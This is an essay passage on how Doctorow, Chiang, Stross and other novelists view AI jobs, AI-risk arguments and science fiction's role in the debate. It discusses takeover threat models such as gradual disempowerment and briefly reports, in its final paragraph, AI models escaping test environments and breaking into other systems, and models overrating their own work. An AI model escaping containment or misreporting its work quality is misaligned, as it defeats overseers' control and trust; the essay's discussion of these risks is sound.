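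He also doubts that people can supervise AI properly, because nobody stays alert for things that rarely happen. Airport screeners are good at spotting water bottles, which they see all day, but bad at spotting the guns and bombs that government testers smuggle past them. AI's mistakes can also look right. A model writing a program may refer to a standard code library by a plausible but wrong name. Hackers can predict that name and publish malicious code under it. An experienced programmer might notice, but bosses most want to replace experienced programmers because they are expensive.

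Doctorow concludes that AI cannot do your job, but a salesman can convince your boss that it can. In the Salon interview *AI doomerism is misplaced*, he says investors don't have to believe that AI can do the job. They only have to think that bosses will buy it, and they have to sell their own shares before the companies collapse.

### Can AI do your job?

The research group Epoch AI tested something close to this claim in November 2026. It reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

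Two details of the trial support Doctorow's picture of the salesman. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard tests, but on real work Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Fable. A boss choosing between them by test scores would not have seen the difference. The models also ranked their own output above better work by people, so a company that used AI to check AI might never find out how much quality it had lost.

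But engineers have also used AI for work that once needed many people. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer, supervising Claude, translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) in the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer led most of the work, with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000.

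Rewriting a program suits AI unusually well because the old version shows what the new one should do. Most software work has no such guide. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

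Doctorow is right that AI usually can't do a whole job to a professional standard, but he is wrong to conclude that a boss who cuts staff must have been swindled. If one engineer with AI can do what used to take a team, the others may lose their jobs even though no machine could replace any one of them. This could happen even if the engineers who remain are centaurs, as they were in both rewrites.

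Radiology is also turning out better than his example suggests. Gommers and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Doctorow had assumed that a hospital must choose between better radiology and cheaper radiology, but this one kind of screening became more accurate with less work. Radiologists were still in charge, so the trial doesn't support firing nine-tenths of them.

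Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, admires the idea of the reverse centaur but thinks it describes a passing stage. On his account, delivery drivers used to drive, now they serve a partly automated van, and eventually a robot will do the whole job. Miessler offers no data, and Epoch's results suggest that many jobs are not close to full automation. But his criticism of Doctorow's advice is fair, because a worker who expects the bubble to burst and the old jobs to return will prepare for the wrong future if AI keeps improving.

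### A wager with the doomers

In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, published in April 2026, Doctorow (2026) says that current techniques are impressive but will not lead to intelligence, and that worrying about intelligent AI is "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". In the lecture he had compared the hope of making a language model sentient by enlarging it to breeding ever faster horses until one gives birth to a locomotive. But sentience isn't what makes an AI dangerous. Seven months later, a language model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which would be surprising if it only guessed words.

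He still calls some doomers "kindred spirits", because he shares their fear of technology in the hands of companies too powerful to regulate. The post followed a panel in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who runs LawZero, a project to develop safe AI as an international public good. Bengio argued that the mere possibility of a superhuman AI doing terrible harm made it irresponsible to take no precautions. This reminded Doctorow of Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that people should live as if God exists, because they would lose little if he doesn't and gain eternity if he does.

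His objection is that nobody can tell when the AI wager has been lost. The world had already spent $1.4 trillion on AI, Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted trillions more, and Musk was talking about enclosing the sun to power it. If all this failed to produce a godlike AI, believers could always ask for more money and energy. This is a good objection to investors, who are betting on superintelligence, but Bengio was asking for precautions against it. If Altman's trillions are a waste, the case for those precautions is weaker, but they would not cost any more.

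The comparison with Pascal also assumes that the chance of disaster is so small that only an infinite stake could make it matter. Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that governments routinely plan for risks as low as 1%, and concludes that a 1% chance of catastrophe from AI would justify substantial precautions. Doctorow could answer that the true chance is much lower, but he would then need a stronger argument about what AI will be able to do than his analogy of the horse and the locomotive.

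Doctorow is frightened of limited liability companies, which he sees as artificial life-forms that people created and can no longer control. He ends by asking doomers to help him first to build open, public replacements for the American technology that the world depends on. Beating the companies might also stop them from building a superintelligence, and if it didn't, he would join the doomers in fighting it. The offer is generous, but somebody who thinks AI could kill everyone by 2030 can't wait until the companies are beaten.

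### Do AI executives believe their own warnings?

Five months later, the companies' own researchers were warning of the danger. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%.

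On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he warned swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Altman and Musk quickly agreed, according to *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (The Times of Israel). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

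In 2017 Chiang had ruled out a deliberate ploy because of Zuckerberg's complacency, but that reason counted for little now that the leading labs were warning the public together. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry imposed the story of AI doom on the public and now seems to believe it. He complains that journalists treat the people who build AI as the best judges of its dangers. Journalists should look for other experts, but Alexander's reply to Chiang about the origin of the story also applies to Ball, since Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Ball mentions, is older than both OpenAI and Anthropic.

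In *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, published on September 17, Doctorow (2026) responds to the computer scientist Cal Newport, who had argued on a podcast that AI executives are truly terrified. Doctorow accepts that some are, but he thinks they share their boardrooms with cynics, who spread the fear because a program that could end the world sounds like one that could replace a workforce. Each group believes it is using the other, and both are partly right. The arrangement broke down when the labs, which are Nvidia's best customers, in effect asked everyone to stop buying its chips. Nvidia's chief executive then said that the chips ran ordinary cloud software.

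This account is more plausible than one in which everybody is lying or everybody is sincere. It also undermines Doctorow's argument in the lecture that AI bosses love doomers because a ban on turning people into paperclips would cost them nothing, since no company expects to make money that way. A general slowdown would cost a great deal, and Nvidia recognized this immediately.

A cynic could still explain a shared slowdown as self-interest, because it would let the labs stop outspending one another. Slowing down alone is better evidence that a company means what it says. Amodei announced on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only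 two or three days. The delay suggests that the fear is real but has had little effect so far.

### One danger or two?

Doomers can accept most of what the three writers say about companies. Coxon complained that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", which is as much a criticism of business as a warning about machines. Firms that want profit and fear their rivals have a reason to skimp on safety, so they may be the most likely to build an AI that nobody can control.

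Chiang's McKinsey essay inadvertently supports this. If most companies will choose an AI that puts shareholders first over one with principles, many will also choose a faster AI over a safer one. Stross comes closer to saying so himself, since he expects the law to fail against software even more badly than it has failed against companies. Doctorow grants doomers a premise that many skeptics deny when he says that people have built artificial life-forms that escaped their control.

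Some AI safety researchers fear what they call gradual disempowerment and do not expect a sudden takeover. In their scenario, companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI because each handover benefits them, until people no longer have much say. Doctorow's radiologist, who signs diagnoses without time to check them, would be an early example.

AI also differs from companies in a way that should worry all three writers. A company needs employees, and employees can refuse. Doctorow recalls that Google programmers organized a walkout over software for military drones, which he says cost the company $10 billion, and he suspects that bosses want to replace programmers partly for this reason. Winter, a reader of Schneier's blog, described AIs as "corporations without employees". Nobody inside such a corporation could walk out, or resign and warn the public as Coxon did.

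## How do novelists see the use of science fiction in debates about AI risk?

Chiang, Doctorow and Stross all object to how technologists use science fiction. Stross has the most complaints. In his 2023 Scientific American essay *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction...*, he argues that Silicon Valley's richest men are spending their fortunes on ideas from books they read as teenagers. Musk wants to colonize Mars, Jeff Bezos prefers a 1970s plan for giant orbital habitats, and Zuckerberg had spent $10 billion on the metaverse, a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Stross ends with the writer Alex Blechman's 2021 joke about a novelist who invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale and a company that proudly announces it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

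The billionaires confirm much of this themselves. Bezos grew up reading Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein and is open about their influence, according to The Economist's *To understand the tech lords, look to their libraries*. Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026) reports that Musk told Pentagon leaders in January 2026, "We want to make Star Trek real".

### Warnings and blueprints

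Stross says the billionaires have mistaken stories written as warnings or entertainment for plans to follow. He also says the politics in the books were bad to begin with. Hugo Gernsback, who founded the magazine *Amazing Stories* in 1926, promoted a mixture of capitalist success, faith in technology and frontier colonialism, and later writers recycled it. Stross compares the genre to a language model trained on the output of earlier language models.

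The economics blogger Noah Smith replies in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* that the argument that billionaires misread science fiction is very different from the argument that it taught them elitism and conquest. He takes the argument about misreading seriously, because Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* to warn people about bond trading and then heard from many fans who wanted to get into it. But if the novels did teach elitism and conquest, the billionaires may have understood them correctly.

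The joke about the Torment Nexus, in which a company builds the very thing a novel warned against, favors the doomers. People who read decades of stories about machines that turn on their makers, and conclude that nobody should build one, are taking the stories as the warnings they were meant to be.

Stross would answer that doomers and builders belong to the same movement. He uses the acronym TESCREAL, which the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for a set of overlapping beliefs that includes transhumanism and faith in the singularity. In a November 2023 talk, he said that this ideology came from "an uncritical reading" of bad old science fiction, according to the blog post *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like...*. Another post, *Science Fiction Is Not a Manual for the Future* (2023), describes that month's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park as a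 collision between AI marketers' hype and an obsession of the Rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky. Many builders and doomers did read the same books, but they drew opposite conclusions about what to do, so the books can't explain their disagreement.

Novelists have also borrowed ideas from technologists. Stross told AFP, the French news agency, that his 2005 novel *Accelerando* drew on the Extropians mailing list, where strongly libertarian technologists discussed self-improving AI and the singularity. His current projects include a story about holy wars over who will set the rules in an AI heaven that nobody has built.

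### What Doctorow thinks the genre is for

Doctorow (2023), in *SF Doesn't Predict, It Contests*, denies that science fiction predicts anything. He thinks science-fiction writers should imagine alternatives and ask whom a gadget serves and whom its owners use it against. By that standard, the Luddites were practicing science fiction. He says these skilled textile workers smashed looms because factory owners meant to replace them with indentured orphans, not because they objected to the machines themselves.

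Doctorow opposes the phrase "There is no alternative". Zuckerberg, for example, used to insist that people could not talk to their friends online without surveillance, as if this were a law of nature. In an interview with Lacy, *Cory Doctorow: AI bubbles, bosses and sci-fi*, Doctorow says that people who worry about AI becoming God strengthen AI companies' claim that the faults of today's AI will disappear, which helps the companies raise money.

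But Doctorow's account of the genre suits the doomers at least as well as it suits him, because anyone who campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence is denying that it is inevitable. In the York speech, he warns that people who assume nothing will go wrong send ships to sea without lifeboats. He also tells a parable, which a doomer could use unchanged, about a bus speeding toward a cliff while the first-class passengers refuse to let anybody brake.

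The parable also shows what is wrong with his claim that nobody can predict the future. He argues that if people could foresee the future, nothing they did would matter, because it would happen anyway. But "the bus will go over the cliff unless somebody stops it" is a prediction, and the passengers can still act on it. Most warnings about AI are conditional in the same way.

In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), Stross says more modestly that authors are entertainers who "sometimes hit the target by accident". He thinks his police novel *Rule 34*, in which non-sentient AI takes an alarming role in human relationships, came very close to predicting a world full of language models.

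### Anders and Chiang on stories about thinking machines

Novelists who accept all this still have to decide what to write, a problem Charlie Jane Anders raised with Chiang in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, published in her newsletter on October 30, 2026. Writers have used artificial people to discuss slavery and the abuse of labor at least since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, and Anders still values such stories as a way to ask what makes somebody a person. Readers don't treat time-travel novels as commentary on real technology, but when she mentions an AI character she has invented, people ask what point she is making about ChatGPT. Usually she isn't making one. She fears that any story about a machine with feelings helps persuade the public that Silicon Valley is about to build one.

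In *Welcoming (Or Not) Our New AI Overlords*, Hoffmann (2023) recalls inventing the AI Gods of the *Outside* novels because the plot needed something oppressive and religious. At first it seemed enough that they were pure fantasy, but by the third book Hoffmann had begun to think that inflated ideas of what AI can do were harmful in themselves.

Chiang replies to Anders that no author can prevent misreading. He says nobody could write anything so straightforward that Elon Musk would be sure to understand it as intended, and that "you cannot adjust for readers who are arbitrarily bad at reading". China Miéville had made a similar argument in a TechCrunch interview quoted in File 770's *Pixel Scroll 4/1/25 Till Her Daddy Takes Her Pixel Away* (2025). He thinks science fiction is always about the present, and that people shouldn't blame it for its bad readers.

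Chiang makes some practical suggestions. A writer can attack the products directly, with a story about how bad language models are, or about an AI whose proposals for dealing with climate change are all terrible. A writer who wants sentient machines can put them in a setting that doesn't look like the near future, such as the distant future, an alternate past or an invented world like Miéville's Bas-Lag. Or the writer can borrow from mid-20th-century science fiction and explain the machine's scientific basis so carefully that nobody could mistake it for a chatbot.

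These methods may spare Anders some tiresome questions about ChatGPT, but they won't stop a determined billionaire from borrowing from science fiction. Stross points out that Musk named his rocket barges after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, even though the novels are set in a galaxy-spanning socialist utopia. Careful scientific explanation could backfire by making a story look more like a plan. A story in which the AI gives only terrible advice is as much an invention as one in which it conquers the world, and events in November would have surprised anyone who took it for a forecast.

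Chiang also told Anders that he finds the industry's account of AI hard to believe because promoters call AI a mere tool, like a hammer, while promising that it will transform the world in a way no hammer could. He prefers the writer Ali Alkhatib's definition of AI as an ideological project to move power from individuals to central authorities. That definition is somewhat useful for studying companies, but it doesn't help predict what a machine will do.

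### Superhuman minds in Chiang's own fiction

Chiang's stories depict events that he argues in his essays could not happen. In "Understand" (1991), doctors give an experimental hormone to Leon Greco, a man with brain damage, and he becomes far more intelligent than any human. He obtains more of the hormone, outwits the CIA and learns to redesign his own mind. In 2021 Chiang argued at length that a gifted person could not do this.

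Chiang told Crockett that philosophical questions, rather than recent research, mostly motivate his stories, and an author can explore an idea without believing it. But the plot of "Understand" is hard to reconcile with his 2017 essay. Greco, who is superhuman, wants beauty and self-understanding and has little interest in ordinary people. Reynolds, a second superhuman, wants to save the world. Neither cares about profit, but Reynolds decides that he can't safely let Greco live, and he wins the fight that follows. In the essay, Chiang offered a benevolent genie and an unworldly mathematician as harmless alternatives to the ruthless machine, but he had already written a story in which rough equivalents of the two fight to the death. The story shows that somebody can imagine such a conflict without using a start-up as the model, though it isn't evidence about real AI.

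"The Lifecycle of Software Objects" (2010) is much closer to what Chiang believes. Ana Alvarado, a former zookeeper, trains digients, software creatures that live in a virtual world and learn slowly, as children do. After the company that makes the digients goes out of business, Ana and a few other owners spend years raising theirs. Meanwhile the virtual world empties, and the only firms willing to pay to move the digients to a new one want to exploit them. No digient becomes a superintelligence, and the threat to them comes from the market. They need simulated bodies and years of patient care, which are close to the conditions Chiang set for machine consciousness in *The Atlantic* in 2026.

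### Writers who took the singularity seriously

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, was the most influential novelist on the other side. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterward. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed human extinction among the possible results. The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superintelligence, but his outer limit of 2030 looks less implausible than it once did.

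Vinge cited the experience of science-fiction writers as part of his evidence. Those who tried to extrapolate carefully, he said, kept reaching a point beyond which they could imagine nothing. This is weak evidence, since novelists may fail to imagine a future for many reasons. His main argument was Good's case for an intelligence explosion. Good had noticed that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed whether people could control a machine smarter than themselves, and he added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

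Some living fiction writers, including Yudkowsky, agree with Vinge about the danger. Yudkowsky has published science fiction as well as arguments for doom, but in 2007 he warned against what he called generalizing from fictional evidence. When he mentioned advanced AI, people often asked if he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He objected that a film is not evidence, and that starting from one makes it harder to consider other possibilities. Stross agrees with him on this point.

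People at AI companies also write science fiction. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark (2026) prints an Oxford lecture on how to deal with the success of AI, followed by a short story about how a singularity might go well. Because Clark co-founded Anthropic, the story is a small example of what worries Anders. It is also an attempt to imagine alternatives, as Doctorow asks the genre to do.

### Is an idea false because it came from fiction?

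Doctorow writes of the "science-fiction inspired cult beliefs" in AI boardrooms, and Stross traces the same beliefs to bad novels. Coming from fiction doesn't make a belief false, though both descriptions could lead readers to think so. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the next year. Wells got the details wrong, since his bombs keep exploding for days, but a general who dismissed atomic weapons in 1940 because they came from a novel would have made a serious mistake.

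The origin of a belief does matter when a person has no other reason to hold it. Publishers and audiences choose stories for their entertainment value, so the popularity of killer robots in fiction is not evidence that killer robots are coming. A person who realizes that her fear comes entirely from *The Terminator* should become less confident, at least until she has looked at the arguments. Instrumental convergence is one of those arguments, and its soundness does not depend on what Bostrom read as a child.

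In *Visions of the Future Should Come With an Expiration Date*, Anders suggests that a prediction reveals more about the person who makes it than about the world. Chiang made a harsher version of this point about Musk. Anders's version applies to everyone, so Doctorow's forecast that the AI bubble will burst would also be mainly evidence about Doctorow.

Fiction can still distort which dangers people think about. Liu (2026), in *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future*, says that so much of the genre is dystopian partly because frightening stories are more entertaining. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), the novelist and historian Ada Palmer says that novels are full of empires because an empire puts power in the hands of a few characters, whereas hardly anybody could write a gripping novel about the European Union. A single rebellious machine likewise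 makes an easier story than gradual disempowerment, which has no villain and no final battle. Governments that prepare only for a rebellion could miss the slower danger.

A vivid story also seems more likely than it is. Suppose a takeover story has six steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last. Each step is plausible, but the whole story has only a 26% chance of coming true. This is a reason to doubt any particular story, but not to dismiss the danger as a whole. If twenty stories each have a 1% chance of coming true, and no two could both happen, the total chance of disaster is 20%.

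Liu uses early cars to show how badly detailed forecasts can fail. Around 1900, about 40% of American cars ran on steam, 38% on electricity and 22% on gasoline. Gasoline seemed the worst of the three technologies, so a sensible observer would have wrongly predicted that steam or electricity would win. But an observer who predicted only that fast cars would kill a great many people would have been right whichever engine won.

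In *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) makes the mistake that Liu warns about. He takes science fiction as his guide to AI because no earlier invention could have replaced humans altogether. If history offers no precedent, that is a good reason to be less certain, but novelists could not foresee the future any better than historians could.

Researchers could test whether fiction has shaped beliefs about AI risk. What Bezos and Musk say about their reading is good evidence that it influenced their ambitions for rockets, but not that it influences anyone's fears. An experiment would be more informative. One group would read a story about a sudden AI takeover, another an equally gripping story about gradual disempowerment, and a third something unrelated. The researchers would ask everyone how likely each danger was, and ask again a month later. If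 people gave higher estimates for the danger they had read about than the other groups did, their beliefs would rest partly on fiction when they should rest on evidence.

Historians could trace the influence of fiction by looking for shared mistakes, the way scholars work out which medieval scribes copied from which. If policy papers kept describing a machine that suddenly wakes up and hates humanity, the idea would probably have come from films, because the technical arguments don't require a machine to do either.

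The timing of public alarm also helps show whether fiction caused it. Alarm that rose after each hit film would point to fiction, but the alarm of 2026 had a different cause. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, holds that AI has always been a science-fictional idea, but he traces the urgent debate about how to govern it to the news that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped their test environments and broken into other companies' systems. The break-ins were real, though stories may have affected how people interpreted the news.
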